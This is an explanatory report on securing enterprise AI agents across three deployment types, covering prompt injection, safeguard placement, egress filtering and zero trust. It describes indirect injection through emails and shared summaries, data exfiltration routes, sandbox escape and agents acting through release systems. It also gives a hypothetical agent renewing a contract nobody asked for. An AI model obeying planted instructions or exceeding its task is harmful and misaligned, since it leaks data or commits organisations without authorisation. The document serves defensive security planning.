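# Security controls for enterprise AI agents: customer-facing agents, shared internal platforms and agents employees install themselves

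## What workplace AI agents are and three ways companies come to run them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Unlike a chatbot built on the same model, which only produces text for a person to read, an agent can search a mailbox, change a customer record, run a program or pay a bill without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software.

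A company can come to run AI agents in three ways. It can offer them to customers, it can provide them to staff on a shared platform, or its employees can install them without asking. All three kinds of agent can use the same model, but the company's ability to check and block what the agent does varies greatly between them.

Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Both a commercial coding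 assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines meet these criteria.

### How an agent pays an invoice

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to pay or ask. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, then chooses which of its tools to use and in what order.

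Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €4,200 of office chairs, and the agent's job is to pay invoices that match an order. A typical run goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a text. It contains the company's standing instructions, the task, and a list of the available tools with a description of each. The harness sends this text to the model, usually on the model provider's servers.
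2. The model returns text that includes a request in a fixed format: open the attachment to this email. The model cannot open anything itself.
3. The harness recognises the request, runs the mail tool, and adds the words of the invoice to the text it sends to the model next.
4. The model requests the purchase order and the vendor record. The harness fetches both from the accounting system and adds them too.
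5. The amounts match, and the model requests a payment of €4,200 to the account in the vendor record. The harness calls the payment tool, which presents a credential (a password, key or token) to the payment system. The payment system checks the credential and pays.
6. The harness adds the confirmation. The model's next output is a closing message with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reduces this cycle to planning, acting and observing, and does not count software without it as an agent. The cycle lets the agent adapt. If the invoice lacks an order number, the model may request a mailbox search for one, although no programmer wrote that step. Developers can list an agent's tools in advance, but not every sequence in which it will use them.

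In step 5, the payment system receives a request with a valid credential, but not the invoice or the reasons for paying it. The credential may belong to the agent, the accounts department or the employee who started the run, and the payment system applies whatever permissions go with it. OpenAI concludes that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent might do there.

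The harness also needs a machine to run on, which may be a company server, a provider's cloud or an employee's laptop. Some systems split the work, with a harness in the cloud calling tools inside the company's network. The machine determines what else the agent can reach, such as files, saved passwords and network connections. Any isolation from these has to come from the machine and the controls around it, because a harness alone does not provide it. Wherever the harness runs, the invoice and the vendor record are still sent to whoever operates the model.

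Connecting an agent to each business system once took custom programming. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, is a common standard for these connections. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools that any agent supporting the protocol can list and call. For example, the maker of the accounting software could publish one server with tools for finding an order and recording a payment, and agents from different makers could all use it. Some MCP servers run remotely, while others run on the user's own computer, where the agent starts them. Canale and Soulis quote a warning in the protocol's documentation that a server on the user's computer "runs with your user account permissions". They also cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of usage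 from tools that change something, rather than only look something up, rose from 27% to 65%.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who types into a shop's chat window that the refund rules no longer apply. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, a document or a tool's output and waits for an agent to read it. The Forum's example is an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. The invoice agent is exposed in the same way because it must open an attachment written by an outsider.

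The weakness is in step 3, where the harness joins the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice into one sequence of text, and the model computes its output from the whole sequence. The harness can mark where the invoice begins and ends, but those marks are just more text in the sequence. Developers also train models to rank a company's instructions above text from third parties, which makes a model less likely to obey an instruction planted in the invoice but doesn't rule it out.

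Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into the name and address fields of web forms. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the command is fixed before any data arrive. Language models in ordinary use have no equivalent. It is also unclear what a perfect separation would look like for an agent, because documents are supposed to influence what the agent does. To process an invoice, for example, an agent has to use the amount, due date and account number written on it.

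The damage from a successful injection depends on what data the agent can read, what actions it can take and what destinations it can contact. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that achieves little against an agent with a few narrow tools in an isolated environment could lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. The Forum therefore advises against relying only on detecting malicious text, and recommends limits outside the model that no wording can override.

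### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when none of the documents it reads is deceptive. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The renewal may pass checks on approved vendors and payment limits, but it commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. An employee would recognise the new commitment and refer it to a manager, while conventional software would stop because it has no rule for renewing subscriptions.

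NIST lists this as a risk separate from attacks. A model that nobody has compromised may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by satisfying a goal literally but in a way its designers did not intend. A filter that looks for malicious text would miss this because there is no malicious text. A rule in the payment system that sends every new contract to a person would stop the renewal. It would also stop an agent that a planted instruction had told to sign a contract, because the rule applies to the action regardless of what prompted it.

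### Three deployments and four questions

The three kinds of deployment differ in four ways. The first is who chose the software, which determines whether anyone reviewed it before it ran. The second is who can send it text, which determines who can attempt a prompt injection and by which route. The third is whose permissions it uses, which limits what a manipulated or mistaken agent can do. The fourth is who controls the machine, which determines whether the company can install a safeguard on it and keep it in place.

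| | External service agent | Shared internal platform | Employee-installed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the software? | The organisation | The organisation, though staff may build their own agents on it | The employee |
| Who can send it text? | Customers or the public, directly | Employees directly; outsiders through emails, documents and web pages | The employee directly; outsiders through whatever the agent reads |
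| Whose permissions does it use? | Usually its own, which the organisation sets | Its own, or those of the employee who asks | The employee's |
| Who controls the machine? | The organisation or its supplier | The organisation or its supplier | The employee or an outside service; the organisation in part, if it manages the laptop |

An external service agent performs a fixed set of tasks for an organisation's customers or the public. The Swedish payments company Klarna launched one in its app in February 2024 to answer customers' questions and handle refunds and returns. Attackers can type to the agent directly, without planting a document for it to read, and can try again as often as the service allows. But the company knows the tasks in advance, so it can leave out tools the agent doesn't need, such as one that would let a refund agent read personnel files.

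A shared internal platform serves many employees and connects to many internal systems. One example is Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which employees can use to build agents for their own work with little or no programming. Companies can also use it to build customer-facing agents. Outsiders usually cannot message an internal agent directly, but it still receives content from their emails and web pages. It is hard to decide whose permissions an agent should use. If it has its own account with broad access, an employee may be able to get a document through it that they could not open themselves. A company that has approved the platform may also not know which agents run on it. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that many organisations struggle to determine how many agents are running and who owns them.

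An employee-installed agent is one that an employee sets up, or connects to work accounts, without the organisation's approval. Examples include Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw, when a developer installs them on a work laptop without approval. Many companies supply Claude Code to their developers themselves, and in those cases it is not an employee-installed agent. An agent on the laptop acts with the developer's own privileges, so its activity looks like the developer's to other systems. Some employees instead give an outside web service access to a work mailbox, in which case the harness runs on that service's machines and there is no agent on the laptop.

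The fourth question leads to the idea of a controlled environment, where the organisation can check an agent's actions before they take effect, and neither the agent nor the user can avoid or alter the check. For example, a payment system might require a second person to approve large transfers, whatever software requests them. A confirmation prompt doesn't qualify if the employee can reconfigure the harness it runs in.

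Published guidance mostly starts from agents that the organisation knows about. OpenAI distinguishes agents that the enterprise runs on its own infrastructure from agents that a provider hosts for it, but the enterprise has chosen to have the agent in both cases. Canale and Soulis object that security research on agents in general also assumes the organisation knows which agents run where. Reid and colleagues come closer to the distinction this section draws, although they study groups of interacting agents. They sort deployments by how far one organisation's authority extends, and find that the available controls and the people able to apply them vary with it.

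### How common approved and unapproved agents are

The most independent figure on approved use comes from a survey of some 7,000 firms by France's central bank, conducted between late February and early April 2026 and reported in *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Among firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, and 25% of those users ticked a category covering "coding tools, AI agents, etc.", which is about one firm in six. That category mixes agents with simpler coding tools, while customer-facing assistants, some of which may be agents, were counted under a different heading. The figure is probably also out of date, because active users of OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's own usage data.

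No comparably independent count of unapproved agents exists. The nearest official evidence covers AI of every kind. In mid-2026 the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. Employees using tools on their own initiative may explain part of the gap. But the 20-point difference does not measure unapproved use, because the employee figure also includes self-employed people and people using AI for study, and a large firm counts as one business however many of its staff use AI.

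More direct figures need careful reading. Microsoft states that 29% of employees have turned to unapproved agents, but the figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, not of employees in general. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release for the telecoms company's annual breach report, puts employee use of "unapproved" AI at 45%. But the report itself, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not", so the figure includes approved use.

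## Classifying an agent and estimating the harm it could do

Before a company chooses safeguards for an agent, it has to classify the deployment and estimate how much harm the agent could do. The procedure below adds the four questions about control to the checklist in OpenAI's guide.

1. List the agent. Record its purpose, the account it signs in with, the machine it runs on, the data it can read and the actions it can take. Include pilots as well as finished systems. The company has to search for agents that employees installed themselves, for instance in laptop records and lists of connected apps.
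2. Name an owner: one person who answers for what the agent does and can have it stopped.
3. Ask who chose the software, who can send it text, whose permissions it uses and who controls the machine. The answers show whether it is an external service agent, a shared internal platform or an employee-installed agent.
4. Estimate the harm it could do if it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.
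5. Repeat the assessment when the agent gains a tool, a data source, more autonomy or a new place to run.

Without a named owner and a separate identity for the agent, a company may be unable to tell afterwards who did what. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, told NIST about private equity firms whose AI assistants sign in to email and document stores with a partner's credentials. It also described insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the agent's actions are logged as the person's. These accounts come from the foundation's members and include no figures, so they don't show how common the practice is.

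### Reach, effective blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for step 4. An agent's reach ("reachable surface" in the guide) is the data it can read, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with the enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision, such as a manager's approval.

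OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It has a broad reach because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If an employee must approve every message, the agent can no longer send anything by itself, so its maximum completed effect is smaller. Its effective blast radius shrinks less because the agent still reads the same records. The reviewer may overlook another customer's details in a draft, or the records may leave by another route that the company permits. OpenAI therefore advises limiting what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

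Only enforced controls reduce the estimated harm. An instruction telling the agent never to reveal a home address does not count, but a filter in the customer database that withholds addresses does, provided the organisation controls the database. Access to read data can lead to harm that a company cannot undo, such as an outsider seeing a salary list, whereas a wrong entry in its accounts can often be reversed. The harm from reading is easy to underrate because reading changes nothing in the system.

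### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They describe one agent of each kind at an imaginary retailer.

| | Refund agent for customers | Shared assistant for staff | Agent on an employee's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Refunds on customers' orders | 400,000 documents | 12 services where the employee is signed in |
| Limits in force | £100 a refund; a halt at 50 refunds in an hour | None beyond the permissions of the assistant's account | Only those inside each service |
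| Maximum completed effect | £5,000 of wrong refunds before the halt | Disclosure of any of the documents to an employee who may read only 6,000 | The worst thing the employee could do alone with the 12 services |

The refund agent can lose 50 × £100 = £5,000 before it halts and waits for a person to restart it. However, a slower attacker who obtains 49 wrong refunds an hour never triggers the halt, and costs the retailer £4,900 an hour, or £117,600 a day, until somebody notices. A second halt at 100 refunds a day would cap the daily loss at £10,000.

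The retailer's shared assistant signs in with its own account, which can read 400,000 documents, about 67 times the 6,000 that a typical employee can read. If those 6,000 are among the 400,000, the assistant exposes up to 394,000 others to that employee, and nobody has to approve its answers. An assistant that worked within each employee's permissions would expose none of them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes the same weakness in a company-wide coding assistant, through which developers could obtain source code they had no permission to open. The number of exposed documents is only a rough guide to harm, because one payroll file may matter more than thousands of old canteen menus.

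The retailer cannot calculate a comparable figure for the laptop agent. The agent has the employee's access to each of the 12 services. It can read from one service and write to another in 12 × 11 = 132 ways, such as by copying customer records from the sales system into a personal file-sharing account. Checks inside a service still work, so the agent cannot complete a bank transfer alone if the bank requires a second person to approve it. But the retailer may not know which services the employee is signed in to, or that the agent exists.

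The three estimates have no common unit, but the retailer can still rank the agents. OpenAI recommends prioritizing agents by what they can affect, what they can complete without another decision and how hard the effects are to reverse. With a daily limit, the refund agent probably ranks last, even though it is the only one that any stranger can talk to.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

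One rule of thumb helps to identify agents that an attacker could exploit through planted text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

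Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) described in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* when it was released in June. The mode uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests, so stolen data has fewer ways out, although planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

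- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the agent, such as a record, a file or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages an inbox. Its developers can remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. Or they can restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft before the assistant sends it.

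The wording of C makes Meta's rule broader than Willison's. For example, an agent might read suppliers' emails, have access to the accounts and be able to change a supplier's bank details, but be unable to send anything outside the company. That last limit means it does not complete the trifecta, yet an instruction planted in an email could redirect the next payment to a thief. The agent has all three of Meta's properties and therefore needs supervision. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader wording because the trifecta covers only the theft of data.

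An external service agent always has property A, because any customer may be an attacker. Its replies go straight to that customer, so it can leak data without an email tool. The company can remove most of the data an attacker could steal by restricting the agent to the signed-in customer's records. If the agent also pays refunds, it still needs a check under Meta's rule. The payment system could do this by confirming that the customer returned the goods.

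Meta's example of a public-facing agent is a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm every booking or payment. Confirmation protects an honest user from instructions hidden on a travel site, but it would not protect a retailer from a dishonest customer, who would confirm a fraudulent refund.

A shared internal platform easily acquires all three properties, because staff want it to read incoming mail, search internal documents and send messages. The organisation can split the work between one agent that browses the web but has no access to internal data and another that reads internal documents but cannot send anything out. Meta also allows an agent to make a one-way switch within a session. The agent browses first, then loses its outside connections before it opens internal systems.

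An outside connection is easy to overlook when an agent seems to keep data inside the company. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and the messages could contain images that loaded from outside servers when the user opened them. As Willison reported in May 2026, an attacker could use those image requests to obtain download links for the user's files.

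An employee-installed agent with access to mail, files and a browser meets both sets of conditions from the start. Willison noted that a vendor can fix a leak in its own product but cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources, a practice MCP encourages. Sometimes one tool provides the whole combination. The MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, could read public comments written by anyone, open private code and publish changes. Willison advises users to avoid this combination, but a company cannot be sure that its employees will do so on agents it does not configure.

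### Harm outside the two rules

Both rules address attacks through planted text, so neither is designed for mistakes such as the invoice agent renewing a subscription without being asked. Meta says that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that even a design that follows the rule can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison also objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can cause harm even without private data. For example, an agent that updates a public price list from suppliers' messages may have no secrets to leak, but a planted instruction could make it publish false prices. Meta's rule is therefore better treated as a minimum requirement than as a test of safety.

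Meta also intends its rule to last only until models can reliably resist planted instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported the results of a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's automatic approval mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and still preferred to keep harmful tools and data away from agents.

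Agents can also do together what none could do alone. Suppose one agent reads web pages and saves summaries in a shared folder, without access to anything sensitive. A second agent treats that folder as trusted, reads customer records and sends email. Each has only two of Meta's properties, but an instruction on a web page can pass through a summary to the second agent, which can then email the records out. To prevent this, the company has to treat the summaries as untrusted too.

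For this reason, Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation has to govern the whole system of interacting agents. In their mid-2026 consultation with industry, they found that companies rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose, but noted that employees' agents may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

An agent can gain power in a similar way by triggering ordinary software. Goel describes a coding agent that runs in an isolated environment but can start the company's release system, which tests new code and puts it into service. The release system has passwords and permissions that the agent lacks, so the agent can act through it. Goel tested such a chain with an agent built on GPT-5.1, and it behaved unsafely in all ten runs without safeguards. Ten runs of a small test agent show that the problem is real, but not how often it would occur in a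 company. An estimate of reach should therefore include every system that the agent can trigger.

### Agents that do not fit neatly into one class

The classes describe a particular combination of software, account and machine, so the same product can fall into more than one.

**An approved coding agent used with a personal account.** A company supplies Claude Code to its developers, but one of them signs in with a private subscription. If the company manages the laptop, its restrictions on files and programs still apply. But the developer's code goes to the model provider under an account that the company cannot configure, inspect or close. The company should treat this as an employee-installed agent until the developer switches to a company account. An inventory that records only product names would still list the agent as approved.

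**A supplier's agent inside purchased software.** An update to an expenses system may add an agent that nobody asked for. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, so non-technical staff get them by default. If the company's administrators can switch the agent off and restrict the data it can access, it belongs with shared internal platforms, although the supplier operates many of the enforcement points. OpenAI assigns the security of such a service mainly to the provider. The customer is still responsible for deciding who may use the agent, what data it can access and which actions need approval. The agent therefore needs an owner inside the company, who should keep new functions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

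**A customer agent that calls an internal platform.** If the retailer's refund agent can query the shared assistant, customers' text can influence an assistant that reads 400,000 documents, and the £5,000 estimate no longer describes the possible harm. The company should assess the two as one external service agent with their combined reach. Reid and colleagues found that customer-facing systems with several stages typically pass on the original context in full. This reduces misunderstandings between the agents, but it would also pass on any instruction a customer had planted. A safer connection would accept only an order number and return only that order's details.

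### What NIST and industry report about the classes

Official guidance offers little help in comparing the classes. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked in its January 2026 request how threats vary with several factors, including "internal vs. external deployment", and whether the effectiveness of safeguards varies with the same factors. Neither question was among the nine that it asked respondents with limited time to answer first. The request did not mention agents that employees install without approval.

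In May 2026, NIST published its summary of the answers, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, respondents widely agreed that agents pose new security threats, that these concerns hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Neither the abstract nor the ten main points in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of more than 80 responses, include a finding on internal versus external deployment. Many respondents favoured placing at least one enforcement layer outside the model, whatever the deployment.

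The Frontier Model Forum says in a brief that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats, while those facing the public are more exposed to untrusted input. This fits the worked example, in which the staff assistant could disclose far more and the refund agent has far more potential attackers.

The consultation by Reid and colleagues gives a better picture of what companies deploy. They spoke to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns. Companies give staff broad productivity agents for work that a person can review or, for code, a program can test. They give customers narrow agents that process documents or answer questions from a fixed handbook, with strict safeguards. Reid and colleagues could not yet identify viable uses for highly autonomous agents facing customers. They thank ten people for these consultations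 but give no counts, so the study cannot show how common either pattern is.

Reid and colleagues classify broad personal agents such as OpenClaw as consumer rather than industry agents. Consumers can approve their own use without a company's risk review, but an employee who connects such an agent to a work account bypasses that review. Consumers are also starting to have agents contact companies' customer services for them. A refund agent may therefore receive requests from another agent, which can keep making them for much longer than a person would.

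## Checking what each safeguard assumes about its surroundings

Only enforced controls lower an estimate of harm, so a company needs a way to tell which safeguards it can count. The answer depends on where the agent runs. A filter that works on a company server may do nothing on an employee's laptop, even if the software is identical. A company should rely on a safeguard only if it meets three conditions:

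1. Every action that the safeguard is supposed to limit passes through it.
2. Neither the agent nor its user can alter or avoid it.
3. The organisation owns what the safeguard acts on (a machine, network, credential or data) and can withdraw access.

Suppose a company wants a manager to approve every payment above €1,000. If the approval rule covers bank transfers but not company cards, card payments above that amount go through without approval. If the rule is a setting in the agent's harness, the employee may be able to switch it off. If the agent pays with the employee's private card, the company cannot stop the payment and can only refuse to reimburse it.

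### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of a check that covers everything and that nobody can tamper with dates from the 1970s, when researchers were trying to secure shared computers. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares each attempt to use data or a device with a record of who may do what. Anderson required that every attempt go through it, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

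In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed complete mediation, a check on every access to every object, among their principles of secure design. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) applies the principle to agents by proposing checks at seven points in their work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record.

Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security agency, and five partner agencies, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation grants a customer-support agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on the stored access decisions. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component can then use account functions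 that should need a fresh check each time, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Anderson's demand for a small, testable mechanism is hard to meet when a decision depends on context. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, give the example of medical details that belong in a health application but not in a restaurant booking. They propose a program beside each agent that intercepts its requests, applies fixed rules to the clear cases and has a model judge the rest. They concede that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies so that the model allows a request it should refuse. Such a judge can meet all three conditions and still be wrong, because the conditions establish that a safeguard stays in place but don't cover how good its decisions are.

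Ownership of the computer has to be a separate condition because a company whose employees install their own agents cannot assume, as Anderson could, that the organisation owns it.

### How to test a safeguard

1. Name the effect to prevent, such as "customer records leave the company". A broad aim like "no misuse of the agent" is too vague to test.
2. List every route to that effect, including the agent's other tools, the employee's browser and other agents.
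3. Try each route with harmless data. OpenAI recommends testing plausible bypasses as well as the intended path, and keeping evidence of what the tester attempted and what happened.
4. List everyone who can change the safeguard's settings, including the user, the administrators, the supplier and the agent itself.
5. Withdraw the agent's access and measure how long it takes until nothing works any more. Stopping a task may leave a valid token with another service.

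Companies often get the second step wrong because the only routes they consider are the tools they meant the agent to use. For example, a company may remove an agent's email tool but leave it with a command line and an open internet connection, which the agent can use together to send out the same data.

If a safeguard fails the test, the company can close the open route or move the check closer to the system it protects. If neither is possible, the company can keep the safeguard to help prevent accidents, but should not count it when estimating the effective blast radius.

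### Ten safeguards in three deployments

The table below applies the three conditions to ten common safeguards. "Holds" means that a company can meet all three with careful set-up, "partly" means that the safeguard doesn't cover some routes or users, and "absent" means that the company has no point at which to enforce it. The marks do not rate how well a safeguard works once it is in place. The columns for external agents and shared platforms assume that the company runs the agent on its own servers. A sandbox restricts a program to chosen files and connections. A gateway is a server that checks and relays tool calls. On a managed laptop, the company can inspect and change settings and software remotely.

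| Where it sits | Safeguard | External service agent | Shared internal platform | Employee-installed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training to resist planted instructions | Partly: no fixed rule | Partly: no fixed rule | Partly: employee picks the model |
| Harness | Short list of tools | Holds: company sets it | Partly: staff may add tools | Absent: employee sets it |
| Harness | Confirmation prompt | Partly: dishonest customers confirm | Partly: staff may not read it | Absent: employee can turn it off |
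| Machine | Sandbox | Holds: company's server | Holds: company's server | Partly on a managed laptop; otherwise absent |
| Network | Egress control | Holds: one route out | Holds: one route out | Partly on a managed laptop; otherwise absent |
| Network | Gateway for tool calls | Holds: tools refuse other callers | Holds: tools refuse other callers | Partly: only where services refuse other callers |
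| Identity system | Separate, short-lived credential for the agent | Holds: company issues it | Holds: company issues it | Absent: agent uses the employee's |
| Identity system | Administrator approval of connected apps | Holds: company decides | Holds: company decides | Partly: misses agents in the employee's browser |
| Resource | Limits on which records an account can open | Holds: customer's own records | Partly: a shared account may be too broad | Holds: at the employee's level |
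| Resource | Payment caps and a second approver | Holds: covers every caller | Holds: covers every caller | Holds: covers every caller |

Several "partly" entries in one column do not necessarily add up to strong protection. On a laptop where the employee has administrator rights, for example, the same password can switch off both a sandbox and a local network filter. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend multiple overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is decisive. This works only if the safeguards fail independently, which usually means that different people or systems control them.

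When a supplier runs the agent, the company may have no direct way to confirm that the sandbox and the egress control are in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers, deployers, tool providers and users each control different layers, and argues that guidance should be specific to each party's layers. The company should therefore ask what evidence the supplier can provide for each layer, and mark as "partly" anything it has to take on trust.

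### One egress filter on three machines

Suppose a coding agent needs to reach the model provider, the company's code store and a public library of software packages. The company runs the agent in a container, which has its own files and network connections, isolated from the rest of the machine. A filter lets the container contact those three destinations and blocks all others.

**In the company's cloud**, the filter meets all three conditions. The company configures the network so that the container's only route out is through the filter. The agent can change files inside the container but not the network outside it, and the developer using the agent has no rights over that network either. If something goes wrong, an administrator can cut the connection.

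The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a similar arrangement for higher-risk agents in interim advice of August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is that the network should, where possible, deny all connections by default and permit only those a task requires. The NCSC also warns that an agent may discover weaknesses in its technical controls and escape from its sandbox. Tran and colleagues point out that even when the filter works, a fixed list of destinations cannot prevent an agent from sharing too much with an approved one. In this case, the agent could publish confidential code in the package library if the filter allows uploads as well as downloads.

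**On a company laptop**, an employee with administrator rights can start the same container without the filter, or run the agent outside the container. The company can prevent some of this by managing the laptop and forcing all its traffic through a company filter. But that filter must also allow the webmail, customers' websites and perhaps hundreds of other destinations that the employee needs for work. An agent running outside the container can contact all of them. The company filter is harder to avoid than one the employee controls, but it allows many more destinations than the three the agent needs.

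The company could offer the same container and filter for an employee's personal laptop, but the employee owns the machine and can change both. The office network can filter the laptop's traffic only while the laptop is in the office. At home, the traffic doesn't pass through company equipment unless it goes to one of the company's own services.

Tran and colleagues draw on Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks, for the general rule that network policies work only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. The filter uses the same software and list of destinations on all three machines, but only the company's cloud satisfies that rule.

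### Why limits at the resource survive best

If the company cannot control the agent's machine or network, it can still control the resource the agent is trying to use, such as a database, mail system or payment system. For example, a request to change a supplier's bank details has to reach the accounting system, whichever laptop it comes from, so a rule there applies to every such request. Full control of a laptop does not let anyone edit that rule. The company can also close the account that made the request.

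OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, for example by setting a spending threshold in the payment system or a rule in the code repository that blocks unsafe changes. Tran and colleagues conclude that the check belongs in the network, because an agent that an attacker has manipulated cannot be relied on to block its own leaks. With a personal laptop, however, the company owns neither the device nor the network, so the check has to be at the resource the agent accesses.

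A limit at the resource protects only that resource, and only until the data leaves it. Once an agent has copied a customer list to a personal laptop, the customer database can't control the copy. The company can also set only the limits that the resource supports, and a purchased online service may not support a daily cap or approval by a second person.

A more serious objection is that a resource often cannot distinguish an agent from the employee whose session it uses. When an employee signs in to a service, the browser stores a token as proof. A program that can operate the browser or use the token can then send requests as that employee. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and here the company has identified the employee but not the program. A rule that lets people but not agents export the customer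 list will fail, because the agent's request appears to come from a person.

The objection holds against rules that depend on recognising an agent, but not against rules that apply to everyone. Take a hypothetical company with 50,000 customer records, whose salespeople each open about 60 on a busy day. If the database limits each account to 100 records a day, an agent in a salesperson's session would need 500 days to copy them all, instead of perhaps an afternoon. However, a salesperson preparing a mailing to 5,000 customers would now need special permission. The cap also doesn't protect the 100 most valuable records, which the agent could copy on the first day.

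Requiring a second approver works on the same principle, as long as the approval comes from someone else's account. If the payment system emails a confirmation link to the employee who made the request, an agent with access to that employee's mailbox can open the link itself.

Limits that apply to everyone also have to allow everything the employee's job requires. They can stop the agent from doing more than the employee could alone, but they can't restrict it to the much smaller set of permissions its task needs. Setting those narrower limits requires giving the agent its own identity, as in delegated access, where the agent acts for a named user but systems can tell the two apart.

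### Does zero trust remove the need for a controlled environment?

"Zero trust" is an approach to security in which no request is trusted merely because it comes from inside the company's network. Tallam traces its development from the time when companies trusted whatever was inside the network perimeter. Google's BeyondCorp replaced this with a proxy that checks each request against the user's identity and the condition of the device. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 as SP 800-207, extended the idea to the whole enterprise by making every access subject to a policy decision, wherever it comes from.

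Agents still need a controlled environment even if every resource checks every request. Those checks should make an agent's network location irrelevant, and a refund agent does not become safer by running inside the office network. But a policy decision is only as reliable as the information about who or what is making the request, which is a problem with employee-installed agents.

The company usually cannot verify the condition of a personal laptop. It can refuse all personal laptops or accept requests based on the employee's identity. On a managed laptop, an unapproved agent may pass both the identity check and the device check, because the employee is genuine and the device is in good order. The checks establish that this employee may open this record from this device, but not which program asked for the record or whether the employee knows about the request.

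Tallam identifies a further problem that affects approved agents too. Standard policy systems check one request at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence of permitted requests, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. Tallam proposes considering the session's history and enforcing each decision across the network, the identity system, the endpoint (the machine on which the agent runs) and the data. An action goes ahead only if every layer that applies to it can enforce the decision. This version of zero trust requires more control over the agent's surroundings than the original, including control of the machine. Tallam tested the decision-making component, which took less than ten microseconds per decision, but left testing the full system with live agents to future work.

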